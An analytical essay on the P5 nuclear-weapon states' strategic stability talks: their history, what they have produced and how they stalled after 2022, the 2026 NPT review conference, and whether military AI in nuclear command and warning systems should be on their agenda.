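# Strategic stability talks among the five permanent UN Security Council members, and whether military AI belongs on their agenda

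## What strategic stability means and why five powers discuss it

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P5) are the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. They are also the only countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, recognises as nuclear-weapon states. For more than fifteen years, their officials have met from time to time to discuss nuclear doctrine, nuclear risks and their duties under the treaty, in an informal series of meetings called the P5 process. Armed forces have meanwhile begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that bears on nuclear weapons, and many experts want the five to discuss it. Others doubt that the subject is ready for discussion, or that the P5 process is the right forum. Both sides use terms from Cold War arms control, and much of their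 disagreement is about what those terms cover.

### The same five states, twice

The five permanent members of the Security Council were the leading allies on the winning side of the Second World War. Article 23 of the Charter of the United Nations names them, and Article 27 gives each a veto over most non-procedural decisions. Nuclear weapons cannot have been a qualification for a permanent seat, because delegates signed the Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test.

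Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States did so in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it does not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

Analysts disagree about whether the drafters meant the two lists to match. Trezza (2022), a former Italian disarmament ambassador, argues in *Nuclear weapon states must reassure the world after Ukraine* that they chose the date to fit the permanent members without mentioning their seats. The Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich calls the overlap "largely incidental". The chronology favours Stefanovich. The cut-off included every state that had tested a nuclear weapon by then, so the drafters did not have to single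 any out. And in 1968 the government in Taiwan, which had no bomb, still held China's seat. Beijing gained it in 1971, when the United Nations General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991. Trezza has a stronger case when he insists that the two statuses are legally separate. A permanent member that gave up its nuclear weapons would keep its seat, and a nuclear-weapon state that somehow lost its seat would still be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

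Article VI of the treaty obliges every party, not only the five nuclear powers, to negotiate "in good faith" on effective measures for an early end to the nuclear arms race and for nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control. The article sets no deadline and does not define "effective measures". In comments on the treaty's preamble, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, calls the disarmament obligation vague. The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in a 1996 advisory opinion, reading Article VI as a duty both to hold disarmament negotiations and to bring them to a conclusion.

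In practice the other parties expect the five to disarm, because they are the treaty's only recognised members with nuclear arsenals. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a grand bargain in which other states forgo nuclear weapons if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament. The bargain is under strain. In May 2026 the NPT review conference, normally held every five years to assess the treaty, ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

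This strain is one reason why the five talk to each other. Trezza describes their consultations as a way to prepare common ground for the review conferences, while Stefanovich says the original idea was to coordinate against "nuclear abolitionists". On either account, talks about risk give the five something to show the rest of the membership. It is less clear whether such talks fulfil any part of Article VI, since a state can reduce the danger of accidental war without dismantling any warheads.

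### What the five possess

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) is the most convenient count of nuclear warheads. It is a running tally that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated to the start of 2026. A military stockpile consists of the warheads that armed forces hold for use. The total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

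| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |

Together the five own about 96 per cent of the world's 12,187 warheads. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have some 510 between them.

These are estimates, and the Chinese one is less certain than the American. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) could reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built missile silos. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030. Its forecasters have overshot before. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice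 the Pentagon's eventual figure for that year. This time, however, satellite images show the silos. SIPRI notes that even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile. The British and French arsenals are also set to grow. Britain raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French force and ended publication of its size.

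New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on their arsenals, as Averre (2026) notes in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the main obstacles to extending the treaty were Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry about China's build-up.

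### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. The idea grew out of the question of how a country's nuclear forces can deter a major attack without making an unintended nuclear war more likely in a crisis, a dilemma the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes in *Contemplating Strategic Stability*. Strategists first used the term to mean crisis stability, or little pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Many then added arms-race stability, or little pressure to build more or better weapons in peacetime.

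A hypothetical case shows how crisis stability can fail. Suppose two rivals each keep 100 missiles in fixed silos, with ten warheads on every missile, and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. The side that fires first can destroy the other's entire force with 200 warheads, carried by 20 missiles, and have 80 missiles left. Even if neither government wants a war, each knows that it could lose its whole force by waiting, and that the other has made the same calculation. If the warheads were instead on submarines that the enemy could not find, firing first would no longer bring this advantage, even with the number of weapons and the hostility unchanged.

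Arms-race stability is currently at issue between the United States and China. SIPRI reports that advocates of nuclear weapons in the United States want to load more warheads on existing missiles and reactivate empty launchers in response to China's new deployments. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the country's leaders have sized their nuclear force since the 1960s according to whom they saw as the main adversary, and that they are doing so again in the present expansion. If Zhang is right, an American increase in response to China's will give Beijing grounds for a further one.

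The two halves of the concept can conflict. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, judge that China's first peacetime deployments of warheads would strengthen its ability to retaliate once it has a working early-warning system. If no first strike could disarm China, it would have less to fear in a crisis and its opponents would have less to gain by attacking first. But the same programme gives advocates of a larger US arsenal their best argument in Washington.

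### One term in three capitals

In a joint statement of June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a meaning for strategic stability, which they tied to the absence of incentives for a nuclear strike (Troitskiy, 2021). They promised to seek agreements that would make weapons better able to survive an attack, and to settle an "appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses".

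American specialists have mostly kept to this narrow sense. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, a talk by the former US official Christopher Ford, the most common definition comes from a Pentagon representative at the New START negotiations, who described strategic stability as a situation with no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. American policy has never quite matched this definition. The United States promises to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and that promise depends on some possibility that it would use them first. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, spoke of "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a war between great powers, as quoted by Perry World House. Such options undermine stability under a strict reading of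 the definition, though for an ally under threat they may be what keeps the peace.

Russian usage is much broader. McDowell (2025), in *Stability by Any Other Name*, compares Russian doctrinal documents with the narrow definition. The 2010 military doctrine treats missile defences, weapons in space and long-range non-nuclear precision weapons as dangers to stability. It also mentions attempts to destabilise individual states, which McDowell takes to mean the popular uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. The 2014 version adds hostile uses of information technology. Some of this is inference, because the 2014 version mostly replaces "strategic stability" with "global and regional stability", and McDowell treats the phrases as equivalent. Still, Russian officials have said for years that talks must cover all factors that affect strategic stability. On missile defence, at least, they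 can appeal to the 1990 text. The Russian analyst Dmitri Trenin, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed a still broader definition, which would include ways to prevent any military confrontation between nuclear-armed states.

Beijing emphasises political relations. In a joint statement of June 2016, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin rejected the purely nuclear definition of strategic stability as too narrow and added a political side, which included respect for other states' interests and restraint in the use of force. Political concerns also seem to shape Chinese thinking about the nuclear arsenal. In an essay summarised by Semafor, the China specialist Tong Zhao attributes the build-up largely to a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. This is an analyst's interpretation, not an official definition of strategic stability. Zhao adds that many senior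 Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy, which could make it hard for them to explain it at a meeting.

So an agenda item called "AI and strategic stability" would mean different things to different delegations. An American delegation might prepare to discuss false warnings of attack. A Russian one could reasonably raise AI in conventional missiles and missile defence, and a Chinese one could reasonably raise the wider contest for military dominance.

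### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, are the people and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, list its functions as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands. During an attack these work as a chain:

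1. Sensors pick up the launch. Infrared satellites see the flame of the rocket motors, and ground radars find the missiles some minutes later, when they rise above the horizon.
2. Duty officers assess the signals. They have to work out how many missiles are coming and where they will land, or whether the cause is a test, a space launch or a fault in the equipment.
3. Commanders and advisers tell the leader what they believe is happening and what the options are.
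4. The leader decides, and may decide to wait.
5. If the decision is to fire, communications staff transmit the order with codes that prove it genuine, and crews in silos, submarines or aircraft carry it out.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. An intermediate-range missile from western Russia could reach Paris or London in roughly a quarter of an hour, and one from a submarine close to the coast might take ten minutes or less. Detection, assessment and transmission use up part of that time. Even with a half-hour flight, a leader who wants to launch before the first warheads land may have under ten minutes to decide.

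The pressure to decide quickly is greatest for a state that plans to fire its land-based missiles before it loses them, and weaker for a state that can wait because it trusts its submarines to survive. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and Britain. China is thought to store almost all of its warheads apart from their launchers. That may change, since it is developing an early-warning system and the Pentagon expects it to keep many of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030.

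### Kinds of military AI

In discussing nuclear command, Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" to mean systems that learn from large data sets and produce predictions or new content, not software that follows rules a programmer wrote in advance. Five kinds of military use matter for nuclear risk, and they affect the chain of command at different points.

*Warning and intelligence analysis* belongs to the first two links. Software searches satellite images, radar returns and intercepted communications for signs of an attack or preparations for one. *Decision support* comes next. The software sorts information or recommends actions, but a person still makes the decision. It might rank possible responses to an attack, or predict how an opponent would react to each.

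The other three kinds can affect nuclear command even when they operate entirely outside it. *Targeting and tracking* software finds and follows objects such as truck-mounted missile launchers or submarines at sea, which a country counts on to survive a first strike. AI for *cyber operations* looks for weaknesses in computer networks, either to exploit or to repair them, and these may include the networks that carry warnings and orders. *Autonomous weapons*, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most carry conventional explosives, but an autonomous drone could hit a radar station or missile base that the country under attack regards as part of its nuclear force.

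Outsiders have difficulty establishing how far AI has entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning contributes to many NC3 systems. They write that it is usually assumed to do mainly supporting work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces, and to have no role in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. This assumption is unconfirmed because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret.

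The five kinds also overlap more than their names suggest. Perry World House calls AI a general-purpose technology whose military effects depend on how organisations use it. In peacetime, an analyst can use a program that recognises mobile missile launchers in satellite pictures for warning, to detect that a rival has begun to disperse its forces. In wartime, the same program can supply the launchers' positions to a bomber crew. If the five powers agreed to discuss only AI inside nuclear command, their talks would probably cover the peacetime use but not the wartime one.

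## How the five powers' existing talks work and what they have produced

Officials who wanted to discuss AI among the five would have to do so in the P5 process, which has no charter, secretariat or fixed calendar and does nothing unless all five agree. It has produced two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms, a common format for national reports, some technical work on nuclear testing, years of briefings on nuclear doctrine and a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

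### Origin and working methods

The idea came from the British defence secretary, Des Browne, who in 2008 offered to host a technical conference where the five states' nuclear laboratories would discuss how to verify disarmament, according to Chandley (2015). The five met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009. In their statement, collected with the process's other public documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), they reported discussing doctrine, terminology and nuclear accidents as well as verification. According to Hoell (2019), the process originally aimed to persuade states without nuclear weapons that the five took their treaty duties seriously, and to build enough confidence among the five for later disarmament steps.

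The process began in 2009 or 2010, depending on what counts as the start. The five powers count from their 2009 meeting in London, and in December 2021 they described the process as twelve years old. Diplomats reported in a leaked American cable, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, that the London meeting had produced support in principle for future meetings but no formal process. The regular series began after the 2010 NPT review conference, which adopted an action plan with tasks for the nuclear-weapon states. The five described their next meeting, in Paris in 2011, as the first follow-up to that conference. This is probably why the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) dates the process from 2010.

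The common term "P5 process", which Chandley calls inaccurate, is slightly misleading because the five meet as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Their Security Council vetoes do not apply in the talks, but the need for consensus gives each of them much the same power.

The chair convenes and presides over the meetings and usually reports on them to outsiders. Britain, France, the United States, Russia and China hosted the first five conferences in that order. The recent chairs fit the same sequence, with Russia until mid-2024, then China, then Britain from September 2025 and France from the summer of 2026. If the order holds, the United States is next, but it has not always held. In 2015 France offered to host the next conference, but the five met in Washington in 2016, and the conference France then planned for 2017 did not take place. Hoell records a pause through 2017 and 2018.

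The talks have no secretariat, so a subject stays on the agenda when the chair changes only if the five have agreed to keep it. The best example is the roadmap they adopted in Beijing in January 2019, which had five areas of work: doctrine and risk reduction, the glossary, a treaty to end production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in warheads), the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia, and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Britain reported on these areas in 2020 and France in 2021.

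The rank of the officials who attend varies from meeting to meeting. In Beijing in 2019, a Chinese assistant foreign minister presided, Russia sent a deputy minister, and the United States sent an under secretary of state. For an online meeting of "principals" in July 2021, Russia sent the deputy director of a foreign ministry department. Some meetings are for technical experts only, and the heads of state have never met in this format.

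Sahil Shah, in the British instalment of the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), stresses that the process is for consultation, not negotiation. Even consultation can be slow. According to the cable on Scoop, American, French and British diplomats in London were willing to explore a joint exercise for a nuclear weapon accident, while the Chinese and Russians first had to ask their governments. In the public statement, the five promised to consider ways to cooperate, and without the leak outsiders would not have known who hesitated. Some of their conferences have included sessions for civil society, from 2013, and for non-nuclear states, from 2015, but the five keep their own discussions secret.

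### What the talks have produced

The glossary is the talks' most tangible product. The five agreed to write one in 2009 and set up a working group led by China in 2011. The first edition came out for the 2015 review conference, and the five endorsed the second in December 2021. Each edition took about six years, even though the five governments had been using the terms for decades. Officials now have an agreed reference when they talk about nuclear weapons, but the glossary did not oblige any of the five to change a deployment or a doctrine, and they still disagree over what "strategic stability" means.

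A French-led effort produced a common framework for national reports, which the five had agreed on by 2014. Other NPT members can now compare what the five report under the same headings. Many of those members would also like to question the five about the reports in person.

The five have cooperated on nuclear testing as well as issuing statements about it. They sent experts to joint meetings on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the 1996 ban that is still not in force. In 2014 all five contributed people and equipment to a large inspection exercise in Jordan, and they visited the Chinese data centre that handles test monitoring. In September 2016 they jointly declared that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the treaty, and a Security Council resolution then recognised the declaration, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition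 on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). Few other P5 texts have gained any standing outside the talks. The consensus behind the declaration has since weakened. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, and in October 2025 President Donald Trump threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

Doctrine has been on the agenda since the first conference. In 2021 the five called their exchanges on it a "tangible risk reduction measure", saying they make each state more predictable to the others. Shah thinks the exchanges are useful for basic familiarity but largely static. Delegations give formal presentations, and nobody tests how the others have understood them. Shah suggests that each state instead explain how it interprets another's doctrine and which weapons led it to that interpretation, so that the other can correct it. This would also raise a subject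 the presentations avoid, the gap between what governments declare and the forces they build. Because the sessions are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether any has cleared up a misreading.

The five have found it easier to agree on what they oppose. In 2016 they expressed "deep concern" about approaches to disarmament that ignore the strategic context, and in 2019 they jointly rejected the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a majority of the world's states had backed two years earlier. These statements are at least as consistent with Stefanovich's view that the talks' original purpose was to coordinate against abolitionists as with the official aim of preparing for disarmament.

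### The statement of 3 January 2022

The best-known product of the process is a joint statement, issued without a meeting, in which the five leaders affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed that sentence in 1985, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. The joint statement was the first time all five nuclear-weapon states had endorsed it together. The five states had prepared for a review conference due to open on 4 January, which the pandemic then delayed.

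The leaders also wrote that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. Each government said it intended to strengthen its measures against unauthorised or unintended use. They repeated earlier assurances that none of their weapons were aimed at one another or any other state, and they did not mention AI.

None of this required a government to do anything others could check. Safeguards against unauthorised use remained a national matter, and no outsider can verify where a missile is aimed or stop its crew from changing the target. The first reactions from other NPT members reflected these limits. The New Agenda Coalition, six states that press for disarmament, called the sentence on nuclear war an important signal but complained that all five were modernising their arsenals. It warned that risk reduction without a direct link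 to disarmament encourages "the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". The Stockholm Initiative, another group of non-nuclear states, was more positive but also asked for concrete measures.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, seven weeks after the statement, and Russian leaders went on to make nuclear threats, so the statement failed early as a restraint on behaviour. Others can still hold the signatories to it. In April 2026, the French foreign minister accused Russia at the United Nations of distorting the defensive nature of nuclear weapons, a charge that matched a principle Moscow had signed. China, Russia and the United States repeated the sentence itself in a declaration at Shenzhen in November 2026. But it was never easy to agree on. Thomas Countryman, a former American assistant secretary of state, wrote in March 2026 in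 a companion piece for the European Leadership Network that even a bare restatement was probably beyond the five. His experience in 2021 suggested that each would insist on adding explanations that weakened it.

### After the invasion

The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after three meetings. In the P5 process, the three Western members adopted a policy of "no business as usual" towards Russia, which they applied with varying strictness. In May 2023, ELN/APLN's *Protecting nuclear arms control is a global imperative* (2023), a statement by two networks of security experts, still called on the five to "resume" their talks on reducing strategic risks.

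The talks resumed on a smaller scale. The tenth full conference was held in Paris in December 2021, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists no eleventh. Governments and diplomats have since disclosed the following meetings.

| When | Where | Chair | What the governments disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Riyadh | Russia | That a working-level meeting took place |
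| 23 July 2024 | Geneva | Russia | That a working-level meeting took place |
| 4 December 2024 | Dubai | China | An expert-level discussion of nuclear doctrines |
| September to December 2025 (two meetings) | Not stated | United Kingdom | Exchanges on doctrine, perceptions of risk and practical steps to reduce it |
| Week of 5 October 2026 | New York | France | Nothing by early November |

Joint texts have also become rare. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) states in its introduction that the five issued regular joint positions until 2016 but have more recently been unable to. The documents in the book show that the decline was uneven. Only the host reported after the conferences of 2019 and 2020, but the five issued a joint communiqué in December 2021 and the leaders' statement a month later. The longer gap in joint texts began with the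 invasion.

Britain was cautious during its year in the chair, which Shah attributes to the rupture over Ukraine. It did not want to expand the agenda much or raise the rank of the participants while the war went on. It continued discussions on two subjects, doctrine and risk reduction. In the risk reduction discussions, the five mostly described what each saw as a risk, and they had little prospect of agreeing because their views of the threat differ fundamentally. Russia and, to a lesser extent, China resisted any new measures, though by early 2026 both had become willing to discuss specific tools.

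The process had meanwhile become more important to Washington. New START had ended, and the Trump administration wanted arms control talks that included China and hoped to use the process to bring them about. Pressed at a Congressional hearing in March 2026 on whether the United States had sought direct talks with Moscow or Beijing, the under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, said only that it planned to engage through the P5 process, Countryman reports. According to Countryman, China maintains that taking part in the process is an adequate substitute for the direct security talks that the United States wants. China could therefore use the process as a reason to decline those talks.

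### The French agenda and the review conference

The 2026 review conference opened in New York on 27 April, and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, used the first day to announce what France would do as chair. The full text is in France's *Statement by the Minister* (2026). France would support five things:

1. measures to reduce strategic risks;
2. a moratorium on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons;
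3. the entry into force of the test-ban treaty;
4. discussions on strategic stability, with a view to a new security framework that might eventually cover nuclear capabilities;
5. more transparency about the reports that NPT members submit.

The speech does not mention AI. The first item is broad enough to include it, but France's ambassador did not mention it either when explaining the same five points on 1 May. In *Pillar I*, Lazar-Sury (2026) asked for "concrete measures" to build confidence and lower the risk of escalation, and wanted non-nuclear states to take part in that work. Both French speakers said the talks in the fourth item must be "equitable", because France and Britain have far smaller arsenals than the others. The French agenda consists mostly of old arms control aims, and its two newest concerns, stability talks and test verification, came out of disputes between Washington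 and Beijing.

The conference failed on 22 May. Its president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, did not put the final draft to a decision because there was no consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the immediate cause to a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The previous two conferences had also failed over similar disputes. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies at Zaporizhzhia.

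Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts part of the blame for the lack of consensus in 2026 on the five powers' resistance to serious talk about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together, despite their quarrels, to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons from the draft. The president's text shrank from thirteen pages to eight. The five may well have been able to accept the final version. The American representative said the United States would have joined a consensus on it, and France called it a very good basis for one.

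One of the cuts bears directly on AI. The first draft referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons and to reducing the risks of emerging technologies, including interference with command and control. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), both references were gone by the fourth revision, which kept a milder call to discuss the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. The UN summary does not name the governments that wanted the change. Flatoff and Kimball do not list this passage among the five's deletions, although it would be natural to suspect the five given their work on the rest of the disarmament section.

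France drew a more hopeful conclusion. In *Concluding remarks*, Lazar-Sury (2026) listed two commitments that the five had expressed during the conference. They would start a substantive dialogue on confidence and strategic risks, and they would examine risk-reduction measures that could contribute to disarmament. No adopted document records these commitments, so their value depends on what happens under the French chair. The five have done much of their joint work in the months before NPT preparatory meetings and review conferences, but the next preparatory meeting is not until 2028 and the next review conference not until 2031.

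### The proposal on test monitoring

During the review conference, France, Britain and the United States proposed that all the nuclear-weapon states join multilateral strategic stability talks, and that these cover ways to detect nuclear tests "of any yield". This was the most specific suggestion anyone put to the five in 2026. Its date is uncertain, since the Arms Control Association's November account gives 1 May, while Flatoff and Kimball date the joint statement to 21 May. In a speech on 1 May, Lazar-Sury supported stability talks and called for voluntary measures on test verification, so at least the French version of the idea was public by then.

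The test-ban treaty prohibits any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small, but its monitoring network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a test with a yield of 10 tons in June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, replied that its stations had recorded two very weak seismic events on the day of the alleged test but that it could not establish their cause with confidence. Norwegian seismologists found one signal that could have come from an explosion or a small earthquake. China denies the accusation, and Russia denies similar ones. The treaty would let inspectors visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

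Voluntary monitoring could fill the gap. The treaty permits subcritical experiments, which use high explosives on nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and China, Russia and the United States all conduct them. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads, suggested that the three countries let one another's experts attend with radiation detectors to confirm that no such reaction occurred. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban, considers this a sensible way to resolve accusations that seismic data alone cannot settle.

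China had already rejected the broader talks, although a falsely accused state should in principle welcome the chance to disprove the charge. On 29 April China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, called the American plan for multilateral dialogue an attempt to shift the responsibilities of the largest nuclear powers onto others, and said China had "no interest". American conduct since then has not helped. On 8 October the assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw repeated the charge against China at a public event in New York, which the American mission had advertised by claiming that the norm against testing was an illusion. Several diplomats called the presentation "confrontational". The next day, Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories, contrary to an American news report.

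### The October meeting and the case against the format

Officials of the five had met in New York that same week, on the fringes of the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. They announced nothing, and the meeting became public because several diplomats told the Arms Control Association about it on condition of anonymity. The diplomats said its purpose was for the five to better understand one another's nuclear doctrines and postures, as in Dubai two years earlier. By early November no government had said what the officials discussed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Barrot's five points, the test-monitoring proposal or AI came up.

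The Arms Control Association reports that many experts consider the format insufficient because the five meet infrequently and never at the level of heads of state. Countryman is harsher, saying that after notable results in its first few years, the process became less frequent, more junior and less substantive, with "virtually no visible accomplishments". RUSI, a British defence institute, had doubts even about the better years. *The P5 Nuclear Dialogue*, which it wrote five years after the London conference, concluded that the five had learned to talk but were "still crawling". The table supports the complaint about frequency. It lists six meetings in a little over two and a half years, with apparently no public result beyond a few press releases.

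Those same six meetings are also the main evidence in favour of the P5 process. In that period the United States and Russia had no strategic stability dialogue. China and the United States had held one meeting on nuclear arms control, in November 2023, but Beijing then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Officials from all five nevertheless kept meeting in the P5 process, under Russian, Chinese, British and French chairs, which is why Shah calls it diminished but not defunct. Viet, who faults the five's disarmament record, told an American audience in June 2026 that continued engagement among them was critical, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NPT review conference president urges sustained dialogue among nuclear powers* (2026).

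The defence is sound but incomplete, because the process has survived partly by requiring so little of its members. Secret meetings of mid-level officials cause no government political trouble at home, and no government has to concede anything. If the five sent ministers instead, the United States, Britain and France would come close to restoring the normal dealings they have refused Russia since 2022. Mid-level officials can explain a doctrine, but they lack the political mandate to move from describing risks to reducing them. The process's survival can also do harm if Beijing cites the process as a reason to avoid direct talks with Washington. That objection became somewhat weaker in September 2026, when American officials disclosed that the two governments had been talking quietly about China's arsenal.

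The process would also be of little help in an emergency. The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which exchange notifications about missiles and other forces, are staffed around the clock and, by Shah's account, have never lost contact. Other pairs among the five lack comparable arrangements, and no channel connects all five at once. If a false warning or a misread exercise set off a crisis, the officials who met in New York would have to rely on whatever bilateral lines their governments keep open.

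## Choosing which powers should be at the table

Officials can raise military AI with other nuclear powers outside the P5 process. The United States could discuss it with Russia or China alone. Those three could meet without Britain and France, as their leaders did in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, or the five could bring in India, Pakistan and perhaps others. A useful format would include the states whose weapons and software create the danger, provided they would attend and could speak frankly. The participants would also have to consider how much trouble the excluded states could cause.

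### What each government wants

Washington mainly wants China to join the talks. Trump has sought a treaty with Russia and China to reduce nuclear weapons since his first term, and China has consistently refused, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In June 2020 his arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, posted a photograph of a conference table in Vienna with Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. The Biden administration was more interested in talks among all five permanent members. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, suggested that the five set up crisis communications, notify one another of missile launches and commit to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons.

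China objects to joining negotiations on reductions because its stockpile of about 620 warheads is a sixth the size of the American one and a seventh the size of the Russian one. It wants the other two to make deep cuts first. In July 2020 Fu Cong, who then ran arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would join the next day if the United States came down to its level. China still held this position in October 2026, when The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) described it. China's build-up is slowly weakening this argument, but it could double its stockpile and still have only about a third as many warheads as the United States. China is more willing to meet as one of five. In 2024 it proposed that the nuclear-weapon states negotiate a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first against one another.

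Russia insists that arms control talks take British and French nuclear weapons into account. Soviet negotiators made the same demand in the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, until Mikhail Gorbachev dropped it in 1986. Vladimir Putin revived it in February 2023, when he suspended Russia's participation in New START and said that any return to the subject would require a way to account for the two arsenals. The demand is partly tactical, but it is hard to dismiss. Britain and France, both American allies, have a combined stockpile of 515 warheads, not far short of China's 620. An American negotiator who argues that China's arsenal is too large to ignore will struggle to explain why Russia should ignore theirs.

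Britain and France reply that their forces are independent and already as small as they can safely be. Both have offered to join reductions at a later stage. In 2007 the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said Britain would willingly include its one per cent of the world's warheads once that became useful. President François Hollande said in 2015 that France would respond accordingly if the American and Russian arsenals fell to a few hundred weapons. Both countries have since moved towards larger arsenals. But they treat stability talks as separate from limits on warhead numbers, and in May 2026 they joined the United States in proposing such talks among all five.

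These positions deadlock any talks on reductions. China, Britain and France are all waiting for American and Russian cuts, and Russia wants the British and French included in the next agreement. AI is easier to discuss separately from arsenal size, because a government with any number of weapons can promise that people will decide on nuclear use, or explain how it tests its warning software. But one reason for caution among small nuclear powers also applies to AI. They rely more on hiding their weapons, and a candid briefing on the software that protects those weapons could help an opponent find them.

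### Pairs, the five and a wider group

The shares in this table use the warhead totals given earlier, including retired weapons.

| Format | Share of warheads | Attendance | Frankness | Most important absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 86% | No stability dialogue since 2022 | Good in the past, with long practice | China |
| United States and China | 46% | Quiet talks, disclosed in September 2026 | Possible, with little practice | Russia |
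| United States, Russia and China | 91% | Leaders met in November 2026 | Untested among officials | Britain and France |
| The five | 96% | Officials still meet | Mostly prepared presentations | India and Pakistan |
| The five, India and Pakistan | About 99% | Doubtful | Probably worse | Israel and North Korea |

Two governments can keep a secret more easily than five, and for some dangers two may be enough. Nearly all the warheads on high alert are American or Russian, so those countries have the most to discuss about false warnings. The United States and China lead in AI, and their leaders have already addressed it, in parallel statements on human control in 2024 and in a later understanding on military AI between Trump and Xi. But neither pair can solve the problem facing the other. If Washington and Moscow agreed on how to test warning software, China would still be building its own early-warning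 system without any such agreement.

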